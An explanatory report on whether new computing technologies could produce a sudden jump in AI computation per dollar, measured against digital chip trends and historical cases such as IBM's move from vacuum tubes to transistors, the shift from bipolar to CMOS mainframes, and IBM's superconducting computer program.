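# Could optical, analog, neuromorphic, reversible or quantum computing cause a sudden jump in AI computation per dollar?

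## What would count as a jump, and what must a new technology beat?

Nearly all artificial intelligence runs on digital chips built with a technology called CMOS, which uses billions of silicon transistors, tiny switches that are either on or off. Each generation of these chips does more arithmetic for the same money, and the improvement has been regular enough for analysts to fit a curve to it. Researchers have also worked on machines that compute with light, analog currents inside a memory, brain-like circuits, circuits that recover their own energy, and quantum states. Whether a prototype ten or a hundred times better than today's chips would be a sudden jump depends on how soon ordinary chips would reach the same point.

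### What an AI chip computes

An AI model consists mostly of large grids of numbers called weights. To process a word or an image, the chip turns it into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a grid of weights, passes the result through a simple function, and repeats this with the next grid. Multiplying a list by a grid is called matrix-vector multiplication. For example, if the grid has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and the list is (4, 5), the first output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13, and the second is 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15. To compute each output, the chip repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate.

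Matrix multiplication dominates because its operation count grows faster than that of the other steps as the grid gets larger. Multiplying by a grid of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns takes 16 million multiply-accumulates, while the simple function that follows takes about 4,000 operations, one per output. Training, in which a computer adjusts the weights, runs the same kind of multiplication forwards and then backwards. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) reduce the core of AI work to matrix and vector multiplication. They say this is why graphics processing units (GPUs), which run thousands of such steps in parallel, suit AI better than ordinary processors. In 2017 Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, added tensor cores, circuits that do only matrix multiplication. One first-generation core multiplied two 4 × 4 grids,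 which takes 64 multiply-accumulates, in one clock tick.

Buyers care about price-performance, the useful computation they get per dollar spent on buying and running the machine. Analysts usually measure computation in FLOP/s, floating-point arithmetic operations per second. Promoters of new hardware more often quote TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt of power. At one TOPS/W, each operation uses a trillionth of a joule.

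TOPS/W is easy to misread because an operation on short numbers takes much less energy than one on long numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia's B300 chip at 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, at a rated power of 1,100 watts. The same chip therefore gets roughly 4 TOPS/W at 8 bits and 13 at 4 bits. The figure also depends on which parts are counted. A core-level figure covers only the computing element, while a system-level figure also includes memory, converters, lasers and control circuits. Two TOPS/W figures are comparable only if they use the same precision and count the same parts.

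The five candidates handle the multiplication differently. Optical computing encodes numbers in the strength or phase of light and multiplies and adds them as the light passes through a circuit. Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Voltages applied to the cells produce currents that sum to the answer, and the weights never have to move. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons that send brief pulses, and they spend energy only when a pulse arrives. Reversible and adiabatic circuits perform ordinary digital logic but recover much of the energy that a normal chip loses as heat each time it switches. Quantum computers use quantum states to solve certain problems in far fewer steps than any ordinary computer.

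### Why the timing matters

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that only 27% of the growth came from higher-performance chips, with about 40% from using more chips and 33% from training for longer. Using more chips for longer costs more, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Chips and computing time already make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that have published a breakdown, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

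If the price of computation fell suddenly, developers on a fixed budget could get an increase in computation that they now get only by spending several times more each year. A fourteenfold gain per dollar equals about 20 months of fivefold annual growth in computation. That would noticeably speed up AI progress if spending kept growing, and it would matter much more if investors had stopped paying for the increases.

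### Measuring a jump in years

The most careful attempt to define such a break is *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which the small research group AI Impacts began in 2015 to judge whether AI itself might advance abruptly, and last revised substantially in 2020. It measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrives. For each metric, the group estimates the past rate of progress from historical data and compares each new data point with the old trend. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the invention is 95 years early. AI Impacts calls anything above ten years a substantial discontinuity and anything above a hundred a large one. In this report, a hardware advance counts as a jump if it arrives more than ten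 years early.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends from 21 case studies, ranging from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Some of these discontinuities occurred in records too irregular to show where the trend was heading. When AI Impacts counted only those it judged clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, 16 trends had at least one discontinuity of any size.

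Breaks are probably rarer than that in technology at large, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. It describes its count as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend, yet AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they improved the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though its data on cost were weak. In telecommunications, it found no ten-year break in the product of bandwidth and distance between 1840 and 2015, even though optical fibre replaced copper on long routes during that time. A new physical principle can thus move a technical measure far off its trend without clearly improving cost-effectiveness, and it can also take over an industry without a jump in the main performance measure. Either could happen with a chip that computes with light or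 analog currents.

Computing price-performance is not among the case studies, but AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traces its history. Instructions per second per dollar have risen tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, a period that includes the change from vacuum tubes to transistors. The economist William Nordhaus, whose estimates the group relies on, found that growth averaged 55% a year since 1940, but was under 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% in the two decades after 1980. The same advance could therefore be a jump compared with the trend of the 1970s but routine compared with that of the 1990s.

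### How fast digital chips are improving now

Epoch AI has the most current estimate for AI chips, which divides the combined performance of all the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this figure rose about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a pace that doubles it every 1.7 years. But the estimate rests on twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation in the data.

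Longer records give lower rates. In Epoch AI's overview, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is 32% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who studied 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released since the mid-2000s, found gains of 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% for 32-bit arithmetic, in prices not adjusted for inflation. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, fits a fall of 30% a year in the price of 16-bit computing power. After a 30% price fall, a dollar buys 1/0.7 times as much, so this is a gain of 43% a year, the highest of these rates. Mistaking the 30% price fall for a 30% gain in performance per dollar would change the ten-year improvement from 35-fold to 14-fold.

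Energy efficiency has improved at a similar or somewhat faster pace. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit performance per watt rose 55.4% a year for the best chip of each year. Epoch AI gives roughly 40% a year for leading chips, but the doubling time it reports, 2.7 years, implies only 29%. Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips and finds that the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an increase of about 32% a year. For Epoch AI's data, 29% therefore seems the safer figure.

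All of these series use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach, and mostly the price of the chip alone. Epoch AI has also priced chips as one-eighth of a complete eight-GPU server, which includes the surrounding hardware, but none of these prices includes electricity over the machine's life. Prices also differ in whether they include the seller's margin. In Epoch AI's sales data, Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own use, offers about two and a half times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. This is largely because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers but what Nvidia charges its customers. A challenger that beat Nvidia's performance per dollar by that factor would only match what Google already gets.

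The choice of metric can change the result much more than any of this. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch its numbers, has improved by only 4.6% to 7.8% a year per dollar. Ten years at 7.8% would slightly more than double it. A technology that moved 2.5 times as much data per dollar would therefore count as a jump in memory bandwidth, while one that made arithmetic ten times cheaper would not count as a jump on the usual measure. Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to a May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on an index that also reflects memory and communication between chips, against 2.6 times for raw computation. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither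 is a rate per dollar, but the gap between them indicates how much a measure of peak arithmetic leaves out.

The price of a finished result is the measure at the other extreme. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. On this measure, a fourteenfold hardware gain equals less than two years of progress, and no plausible device could produce a ten-year jump. Computation per dollar is a better measure of hardware because it separates what a new machine contributes from what programmers would have achieved on the old one.

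### Working out the bar

When progress is exponential, the AI Impacts method reduces to a short formula. Let g be the yearly growth in computation per dollar, R the new device's price-performance relative to today's chips, and t the number of years until buyers can get it. Then:

years early = ln(R) / ln(1 + g) − t

A new device's lead over the trend is the number of years ordinary chips would need to improve by a factor of R, minus the t years the device takes to arrive. This lead must be at least ten years to count as a jump, so R must be at least (1 + g)^(10 + t), where g is the yearly improvement in ordinary chips. If g is 30%, a device on sale today must offer 1.3^10, or about 14 times as much computation per dollar as current chips. If g is 40%, it must offer about 29 times as much.

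The later a new device arrives, the better it must be. Digital chips that improve by 30% a year will be 3.7 times better in five years, or 5.4 times better at 40% a year. A device due in five years must beat those improved chips by the full ten-year margin.

| Yearly gain of digital chips per dollar | Gain over today's chips needed for a jump, device on sale now | Same, device on sale in five years | How early a 100-fold device would be if it went on sale in five years |
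|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 times | 51 times | 12.6 years |
| 40% | 29 times | 156 times | 8.7 years |
| 49% | 54 times | about 400 times | 6.5 years |

A tenfold gain would not be a jump at any of the three rates, even if the device were on sale now. It would be 8.8 years ahead of the trend at 30% a year and 6.8 years ahead at 40%. A hundredfold gain would be a jump at all three rates if it were available today, but only at the slowest rate if it took five years to arrive. R is the gain per dollar for a whole working machine, so a hundredfold improvement in a computing core's TOPS/W does not mean R = 100.

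The two lower rates are a fairer baseline than the 49% figure, which covers only three years and owes much to a single product generation. Even that generation fell far short of a jump. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which equals about two and a half years of progress at 30% a year. Progress in digital chips may also slow. Smaller number formats were one source of past gains, but Epoch AI notes that the common formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. If progress settled at 20% a year for long enough to become the new trend, a device sold then would need only a sixfold advantage over the chips of the day.

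## Did the change from vacuum tubes to transistors cause a jump?

Computer makers switched from vacuum tubes to transistors in the late 1950s. This was the most drastic hardware change since electronic computers began, which makes it the natural precedent for anyone who expects a sudden gain from light or analog memory. Within about three years, transistors made computers smaller, cooler and several times faster. But the gain in computation per dollar was equivalent to only about three to six years of the progress tube computers were already making, less than the ten years that would count as a jump.

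### From the first transistor to the last tube computer

A vacuum tube contains a heated filament that gives off electrons, and a small voltage controls how many of them cross the vacuum. A transistor controls a current inside a piece of semiconductor, so it has no filament that must be kept hot and can burn out. Physicists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, made the first transistor in 1947.

The transistor took more than a decade to reach the large computers that customers could buy. Early transistors were expensive and unreliable, and the first machines that used them were experiments. A group at the University of Manchester had a small one running in November 1953, and Bell Labs built another for the US Air Force soon afterwards. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, dates the transistor's introduction into computers to 1953–1956. But the 709, a large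 scientific computer that IBM announced in January 1957, still used tubes. Other makers used both tubes and transistors. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation Over Time*, count 5,200 tubes and 1,200 transistors in the UNIVAC II of 1957.

A military contract pushed IBM to switch to transistors. Sylvania, which handled the data processing for a network of missile-warning radars, had to use transistor computers, and IBM designed one for it in a hurry. According to the wiki article *IBM 7090*, the engineers took the power supplies, back panels and memory unit from Stretch, a more powerful IBM machine also in development. IBM announced the 7090 in December 1958 and shipped the first in November 1959. It discontinued the 709 in April 1960, only about three years after announcing it, according to *IBM 709* on the same wiki.

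Columbia University's *The IBM 7090* calls the machine the first commercial computer with transistor logic, setting aside IBM's earlier 608, which was not a general-purpose stored-program computer. That claim is probably too strong, because Koomey and colleagues list three other 1959 machines with transistors and no tubes, from Burroughs, NCR and General Electric. The last mainly tube-based computer in their sample dates from 1958, while tubes last until 1961 in Nordhaus's data. So transistors took about eleven years to reach large commercial computers, and then only about three to replace tubes in new designs.

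### What transistors changed and what they left alone

In its customer bulletin *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), IBM promised that the 7090 would need up to 70% less power and air conditioning than the 709, and up to 50% less floor space. IBM also promised greater reliability but gave no failure rates. Koomey and colleagues explain that lower power use and reliability go together because heat makes components fail, and failures were a major problem in machines with thousands of tubes.

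IBM also compares the speed of the two machines on seven arithmetic and logical operations. The 7090 is 5.0 times as fast at simple addition, 6.4 times as fast at multiplying floating-point numbers, and 7.1 times as fast at dividing whole numbers. These figures support the usual claim of "six times the speed", though IBM claims only "at least five times".

Some of that speed came from faster memory rather than from putting transistors into the arithmetic circuits. Both machines kept their data in core memory, a grid of tiny magnetic rings that each hold one bit. The 709 could read or write its memory once every 12 microseconds, and the 7090 once every 2.4. An addition took two memory cycles on both machines, or 24 microseconds on the 709 and 4.8 on the 7090, so addition sped up exactly as much as the memory did. A 7090 with the 709's memory would probably have added numbers little faster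 than the 709. Transistor circuits may have helped make the memory faster, but IBM's bulletin does not separate out their contribution. Multiplication and division, which keep the arithmetic circuits busy for longer, sped up more than fivefold.

Other parts of the system changed less. The 7090 could read magnetic tapes written on other IBM machines, and its fastest tape drives delivered 62,500 characters a second, compared with 41,667 for the next fastest that IBM offered with it. Jobs that spent most of their time waiting for tape therefore gained less. The software barely changed, so customers could move to transistors without rewriting their programs. The 7090 could run programs written for the 709, with small exceptions such as instructions for a magnetic drum that the new machine lacked, and IBM supplied the 709's programming system as the main one for the 7090.

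### How much more computing did a dollar buy?

The 709 and the 7090 make an unusually clean comparison because IBM built them within about a year of each other to run the same programs, the 709 with tubes and the 7090 with transistors. Sources broadly agree on their speeds but disagree on their prices.

The wiki article *IBM 7090* says the 7090 had six times the performance of the 709 for "one third more". But it gives a starting price of $2.9 million for the 7090, and the companion article gives $2.6 million for the 709, a difference of only 12%. Another claim is that the 7090 rented for half as much as the 709. IBM's bulletin contains no prices and states only that the 7090 "costs less to install and operate than the 709". That is evidence against a price one third higher, but not conclusive, since a customer could save on wiring, cooling and electricity and still pay IBM more.

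McCallum's list of machines, *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, also gives purchase prices of $2.54 million for the 709 and $2.31 million for the 7090, which make the transistor machine 9% cheaper. But it gives monthly rents of $40,000 and $64,000, which make the 7090 60% more expensive. The rents are a poor comparison because the list gives the 709 an eighth of the 7090's memory. The purchase prices are also poor evidence of what anyone paid, because both equal the same constant divided by an earlier author's estimate of how much machine time a dollar bought.

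The exact price matters less than it might seem. The table shows the 7090's gain per dollar at each price, assuming it was six times as fast, and the equivalent years of progress at Nordhaus's average of 55% a year. For example, a gain of 4.5 times equals ln(4.5) / ln(1.55) = 1.50 / 0.438 = 3.4 years of progress.

| Price claim | 7090's price relative to the 709's | Computation per dollar relative to the 709's | Years of progress at 55% a year |
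|---|---|---|---|
| Half the rental | 0.50 | 12 times | 5.7 |
| McCallum's purchase prices | 0.91 | 6.6 times | 4.3 |
| Prices in the two wiki articles | 1.12 | 5.4 times | 3.8 |
| One third more | 1.33 | 4.5 times | 3.4 |
| McCallum's monthly rents | 1.60 | 3.8 times | 3.0 |

Tube computers would also have improved during the year or so between the two machines' first deliveries, which leaves the 7090 about two to five years early. At 55% growth a year, a jump would have required an immediately available machine with about 80 times as much computation per dollar. Even the most favorable price for the 7090, combined with its best speed ratio, gives only 14 times as much.

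Nordhaus's data show computation per dollar growing 57% a year from 1945 to 1955, the decade that should set the baseline. The conclusion would change if growth in the 1950s had been below 28% a year, because a twelvefold gain would then have equalled at least ten years of progress. However, the slow decades in his data came only after the change to transistors.

A more serious weakness is that this comparison covers one pair of machines from one company, IBM, which decided how much of the saving to pass on. If IBM kept part of the saving as profit, the prices understate how much cheaper transistors made computing. Even so, the price buyers pay determines how much computation gets done.

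### Checking against larger sets of machines

Most of the data on computers of this period go back to Kenneth Knight, who in 1966 rated 225 machines introduced between 1944 and 1963. Knight wanted a measure of useful computing power that took in more than the speed of addition. For a machine that stores numbers in words of fixed length, his formula is:

P = 10^12 × [(L − 7) × T / (32,000 × 29)]^x / (t_c + t_io)

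P is the computing power in operations per second, L is the length of a word in bits, and T is the number of words in memory. The time t_c is how long the processor takes for a million operations in a typical mix, and t_io is how long it is then idle while waiting for input and output. Both are in microseconds. The bracket equals 1 for a machine with 32,000 words of 36 bits each, close to a fully equipped 7090, so P for such a machine depends only on its speed. A smaller memory lowers the rating. The exponent x is one half for scientific work and one third for commercial work. Knight had no way to measure how much memory mattered, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other specialists and used their opinions in the formula.

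McCallum's list uses Knight's ratings, combined into one figure per machine. By these figures, the 7090 was 15 times as powerful as the 709, or nearly 17 times per dollar. But they also put the 709 about 30% below the 704, the machine it replaced, which cannot be right. IBM's bulletin lists the same 12-microsecond memory cycle for both, and the 709, unlike the 704, could compute while reading and writing tape. The error is in Knight's scientific rating for the 709, which is 1,869 operations a second, against 10,670 for the 704 and 97,350 for the 7090. A misplaced decimal point would explain it. If the rating were 18,690, the 7090 would be 5.2 times as fast as the 709 on scientific work, almost exactly what IBM claimed. Even the 57-fold gain per dollar that the uncorrected rating implies for scientific work alone would equal only 9.2 years of progress.

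Using the 704 as the baseline avoids this problem. In McCallum's figures, power rose 10.5-fold and price rose 35% between the 704 in 1956 and the 7090 in 1959, a 7.7-fold gain per dollar. At 55% a year, that gain would have taken 4.7 years, so the 7090 was less than two years ahead of trend. Transistors may not account for all of this lead. Knight's data supported a rule of the time called Grosch's law, which held that computing power rose with the square of price, so a more expensive machine gave more computation per dollar whatever its components.

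Knight's numbers have other weaknesses. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, a blog post that refits his data with modern software, points out that he never explained where his cost figures came from. It also fails to reproduce his result for scientific work. Knight found that performance rose with price to the power 1.92, while the refit gives 3.56. Knight also estimated a much steeper trend than Nordhaus did, with scientific operations per dollar improving 81% a year between 1950 and 1962. At that rate, the gains in the table above equal only two to four years of progress.

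Nordhaus's study covers many more years and corrects for inflation, but its cost figure for the 1950s is almost certainly a hundred times too high. He gives the median cost of a million units of computing power, in 2006 dollars, as $25.70 for machines of the 1940s, $76.40 for the 1950s and $0.0338 for the 1960s. Only $0.764 for the 1950s fits the yearly rates at which he reports cost fell between periods, and only that value implies the same number of years between periods as his figures for computing speed. With the uncorrected figure, computing would have become three times more expensive in the 1950s and then more than two thousand times cheaper in the 1960s, which would make the transistor appear to have caused a huge jump.

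With the correction, the cost of computation fell 34-fold from the 1940s to the 1950s and 23-fold from the 1950s to the 1960s. Because the medians are not exactly ten years apart, these falls correspond to 48% and 53% more computation per dollar each year. Growth sped up slightly as transistors took over, but there was no sudden jump.

Nordhaus reaches the same conclusion with a regression that fits a line to the logarithm of cost and lets the slope change every ten years, starting in 1945. Computation per dollar grows by 57% a year from 1945 to 1955 and by 53% a year from 1955 to 1965, the decade when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This slowdown is only about a quarter of its standard error. A jump worth ten years of progress in that decade would have roughly doubled the slope, a change of about four standard errors, and would have been hard to miss. A jump worth two or three years could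 easily be lost in the noise, so the regression is consistent with the comparison of the 709 and 7090 but doesn't add much precision.

The main break in Nordhaus's series comes earlier, around 1944, when relays and then tubes were replacing mechanical calculators. The median cost fell just 3.6-fold between machines of 1900–1939 and those of the 1940s, a smaller gain than the 7090 made over the 709 on every price in the table. But computation per dollar had been improving by only about 3% a year, and at that rate a 3.6-fold gain would have taken more than 40 years. It took about 24, so the machines of the 1940s were nearly twenty years early. Nordhaus warns that his estimates for the years before 1945 may contain large errors, so the exact lead is uncertain. The comparison still explains why the transistor, a better invention by almost any standard, changed the cost trend less, because tube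 computers were already improving by more than half every year.

### Why energy use improved more than cost

One set of data, on energy efficiency, does seem to show a jump. Koomey and colleagues divided the computing power of historical machines by their measured electricity use, and described the move from tubes to transistors as "a large jump in computations per kWh". By their figures, the vacuum-tube IBM 704 performed 305,000 computations per kilowatt-hour, and the transistor-based 7090, three years later, performed 8.55 million, 28 times as many.

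The gain was large, but it fell short of the ten-year measure. Computations per kilowatt-hour on tube machines doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958. Extending that trend to 1959 gives about 218,000 for an average machine, so the 7090 was 39 times better than expected, or about seven years ahead. Measured from the 704, which was unusually efficient for a tube computer, the 7090 made 6.5 years of progress in three, so it was 3.5 years early. The trend is based on ten machines, and the true rate could have been slower. At 34% a year, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, the 7090 would have been 8.5 years early by the same comparison.

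Not every transistor computer shared in the gain. Koomey and colleagues note that the most and least efficient machines of 1959 to 1961 differed by about two orders of magnitude. The machines at both ends of that range used only transistors. NCR's 304, another all-transistor machine from 1959, did fewer than half as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the tube-based 704. Designers were still working out how to use the new device.

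The 7090 had 10.5 times the computing power of the 704, which raised computation per unit of energy and computation per dollar by the same factor. It also drew 28 kilowatts instead of 75, which brought the energy gain to 28-fold, but its price was a third higher, which cut the gain per dollar to 7.7-fold. Koomey and colleagues estimate that a logic gate built from transistors used about a tenth of the power of one built from tubes. This helped shrink the electricity bill, but the bill was already small.

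An IBM 704 rented for $32,000 a month, or $384,000 a year, according to McCallum's figures. Running it for 2,000 hours a year, as Nordhaus assumes in his cost estimates, took 150,000 kilowatt-hours. Even at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, far more than businesses paid in the 1950s, that electricity would have cost $15,000, or about 4% of the rent. Cooling might have doubled that. A transistor computer that used no electricity at all would therefore have saved its user less than a tenth of the yearly cost. The rest paid for the memory, tape drives, engineering and IBM's profit, and replacing tubes with transistors did much less to reduce those.

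## Why did some later challengers replace the dominant technology while others failed?

After transistors replaced vacuum tubes, several technologies challenged standard silicon circuits, and most never reached paying customers. IBM worked on superconducting logic for almost twenty years, the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray spent about ten on gallium arsenide, and Bell Labs built a small processor that computed with light, but none of these projects led to a computer that sold. IBM did switch its mainframes from bipolar transistors to CMOS in the 1990s, although its first CMOS machines were far slower than the ones they replaced. CMOS succeeded because IBM was already mass-producing it for other products and because it was improving much faster than bipolar.

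### How CMOS took over the mainframe

Mainframes are the large, reliable computers that banks and airlines use to process transactions. Their builders long preferred bipolar transistors, which switched faster than CMOS. The fastest bipolar circuits give off heat even when idle, because a steady current always flows through them and the inputs only steer it from one path to another. A CMOS gate pairs two kinds of transistor so that one is off whenever the other is on, and it draws little current except when switching. In 1990 the newest mainframes from IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi all used bipolar circuits and water cooling, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*.

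Heat and factory costs were making bipolar chips harder to improve. Three IBM retirees, Guadagno, Nasser and Price, recall in *The History of the Mainframe* that each cooling module had to carry away about 2,700 watts and that IBM could not afford a factory for the next bipolar generation. Bipolar performance was doubling about every four years, compared with 18 months for CMOS. Mainframes also faced competition from small computers. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) compares a typical $1.5 million mainframe with a $10,000 personal computer that was half as fast. The PC did about 75 times as much computation per dollar, though the mainframe had faster memory access and faster connections to storage. IBM's mainframe revenue fell from $13 billion in 1990 to a projected $7 billion in 1993, according to Javed's *Lessons from IBM*, which draws on the memoir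 of Louis Gerstner, IBM's chief executive from 1993.

IBM had an alternative ready because its engineers in Böblingen, Germany, had been developing CMOS processors for small mainframes since the early 1980s, as the Dutch magazine Computable reports. But the first of these chips for IBM's System/390 mainframes ran at about 70% of the speed of a single-processor machine from 1982, according to Tech Monitor, and IBM planned to make up the difference by linking as many as 192 of them.

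According to Guadagno and colleagues, the capacity of IBM's most powerful single machine fell from 405 million instructions per second (MIPS) in 1993 to 66 in 1994, then recovered to 186 in 1995, 413 in 1996 and 1,148 in 1998. IBM says in its company history that its 1994 CMOS servers more than tripled performance and cut energy costs by 40%. IBM was probably comparing the new servers with smaller models, because the capacity of its largest machine fell that year.

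A slower technology that improves faster will catch up after a predictable time:

years to catch up = log2(G) / (1/Dn − 1/Do)

G is the initial performance gap, and Dn and Do are the doubling times of the new and old technologies in years. With a sixfold gap and doubling times of 1.5 and 4 years, CMOS would have needed 6.3 years to catch up. It took less time because IBM's largest CMOS machines nearly doubled in capacity every year, helped by a design that put up to ten processors on one module. The 1998 machine was the first to beat the about 960 MIPS that bipolar would have reached by doubling every four years.

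The savings in hardware and power were much larger than the gain in speed. Guadagno and colleagues compare the H6, a late bipolar machine, with the CMOS models known as G4 and G5:

| | Bipolar H6 | CMOS G4 and G5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,960 | 30 |
| Modules holding the chips | 56 | 1 |
| Floor space, square feet | 672 | 52 |
| Power, kilovolt-amperes | 144 | 5 |
| Capacity, MIPS | about 465 | about 440 (G4), 1,040 (G5) |

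These capacities differ by 10% to 15% from the retirees' yearly figures, but that hardly affects the comparison, because even the slower G4 did about 27 times as much work per unit of power as the H6.

IBM made the chips with the same process it used for its PCs, workstations and Unix servers, so it no longer had to pay for a separate technology. Its customers could keep their software because programs for the older System/370 ran on System/390 with little or no change. The transition still led IBM to cut half its workforce in New York's Hudson Valley and close its Kingston site.

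Even this success was not a jump in computation per dollar. Javed says the price of a unit of mainframe processing fell from $63,000 to $2,500 over seven years, a 25-fold gain, or 59% a year. At 55% a year, the long-run average in Nordhaus's data, the same gain takes 7.4 years, so IBM was less than half a year ahead of that trend. Some of the fall came from lower profit, because IBM had been charging almost 50% more than its competitors. Gerstner later told eWeek that a unit of mainframe power cost a hundredth of what it had when he arrived, but that comparison probably covers a longer period. Compared with earlier mainframes alone, the change would be a jump only if their computation per dollar had been growing by less than about 21% a year.

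### What a logic device must be able to do

A device can switch very quickly in a laboratory and still be useless for building a computer. Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, explained why in *What Makes a Good Computer Device?* (1985). David Miller, who invented optical switches at Bell Labs, listed similar requirements for devices that compute with light in *Are Optical Transistors the Logical Next Step?* (2010).

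A signal in a computer passes through many gates in a row, and each one weakens or distorts it. If each gate passed on 90% of the signal it received, only 12% would remain after 20 gates. A transistor gate prevents this through signal restoration: it connects its output to the power supply or to ground, so a weak input still produces a full-strength output. Gates must also cascade, meaning that one gate's output can serve as the next gate's input. An optical gate that takes in one color of light and emits another cannot drive a second gate of the same kind. Finally, each output must be able to drive at least two inputs, called a fan-out of two, so a gate must deliver more signal than it receives.

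Keyes emphasized tolerance of variation. No factory makes a million identical devices, so a circuit that works only when each device is held at an exact operating point will fail on a large chip. Miller calls this requirement the absence of critical biasing. He also requires that a gate's output not disturb its input, and that 0 and 1 remain distinguishable after some light is lost along the way.

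### IBM's superconducting computer

A Josephson junction is two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator. Current up to a critical value flows through the junction with no voltage. Above that value, a voltage of a few thousandths of a volt appears across the junction within trillionths of a second. IBM cooled its junctions to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. According to Mody's *Between research and development* (2016), IBM researcher Juri Matisoo proposed a logic element based on such a junction in April 1965, and IBM built a program around his work after 1967. From late 1972 the US National Security Agency paid about a quarter of the cost, hoping for a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes. By the early 1980s the program employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year. Mody puts the total at roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will the NSA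 Finally Build Its Superconducting Spy Computer?* gives about the same figure.

The press had high expectations. Mody quotes an October 1982 *National Geographic* article that described a refrigerated machine the size of a grapefruit, running 60 million instructions per second (MIPS), ten times as many as the fast computers of the day. But according to figures from Guadagno and colleagues, IBM's largest silicon mainframe already ran at 24 MIPS that year and reached 78 by 1987.

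IBM's own estimates were more modest. In 1980 a committee under physicist Emerson Pugh projected how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years, and concluded that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a bipolar chip using the same power. Even a sixfold gain at no extra cost would have equaled only 4.1 years of progress at 55% a year. A task force then voted 12 to 3 to cancel the program. Joseph Logue, an engineer who had helped IBM adopt transistors in the 1950s, persuaded the company to give him two more years. A second study was less favorable than the first, and IBM ended the program on 23 September 1983.

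*Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) describes the technical problems from inside the company. Gate delays were as short as 13 trillionths of a second, but the most complex prototype needed 3.7 billionths of a second for each cycle, almost 300 times longer. Each cycle had to cover about ten levels of logic, several crossings between chips, a memory access and a reset. Once a Josephson gate switched, it stayed switched until the power supply reversed direction, and if the reversal was too quick, the gate occasionally failed to reset. The engineers thought they could keep such failures rare with a cycle of two billionths of a second, but probably not with a cycle of one billionth.

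The gates also came close to failing Keyes's test for variation. Each one carried a current just below its critical value, so that a small input would push it over. Random heat could do the same, so designers had to keep a safety margin and set a minimum critical current of about 100 microamperes. Smaller devices therefore could not run on smaller currents, and the heat per unit of area would have risen as the chips shrank. Gallagher and colleagues note that the same problem put an end to bipolar silicon about a decade later.

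Memory held IBM's superconducting computer project back more than logic did. The machine needed a fast 4,096-bit memory chip, which IBM never built, so the prototype used a length of wire to delay the signal for as long as a memory access would take. Fujitsu demonstrated a superconducting chip with that capacity in 1988, but by then IBM had a silicon chip with slightly more capacity that could be accessed in less than a billionth of a second and worked at room temperature. Manufacturing went better, although critics had expected it to be the weak point. A pilot line kept critical currents within 10% to 15% across a chip and met most of its targets by mid-1983.

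Logue thought IBM had run the program so badly that nobody could tell whether the technology or the management was at fault. Most of the veterans Mody interviewed disagreed, though they admitted that basic choices, such as whether to use lead or niobium, stayed open too long. They accepted that IBM was right to cancel the program but differed on whether the main reason was the memory, the reset failures or silicon's unexpected progress. A Japanese government program that ran from 1981 to 1989 reached the same conclusion as IBM.

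Keyes did not foresee any of this. In 1975 he called Josephson devices the "most likely candidate" for much larger and faster computers, and in 1985 he wrote that such limits "must be discovered by expensive experience". The criteria explain the failure well, but the experts who understood them best did not use them to predict it.

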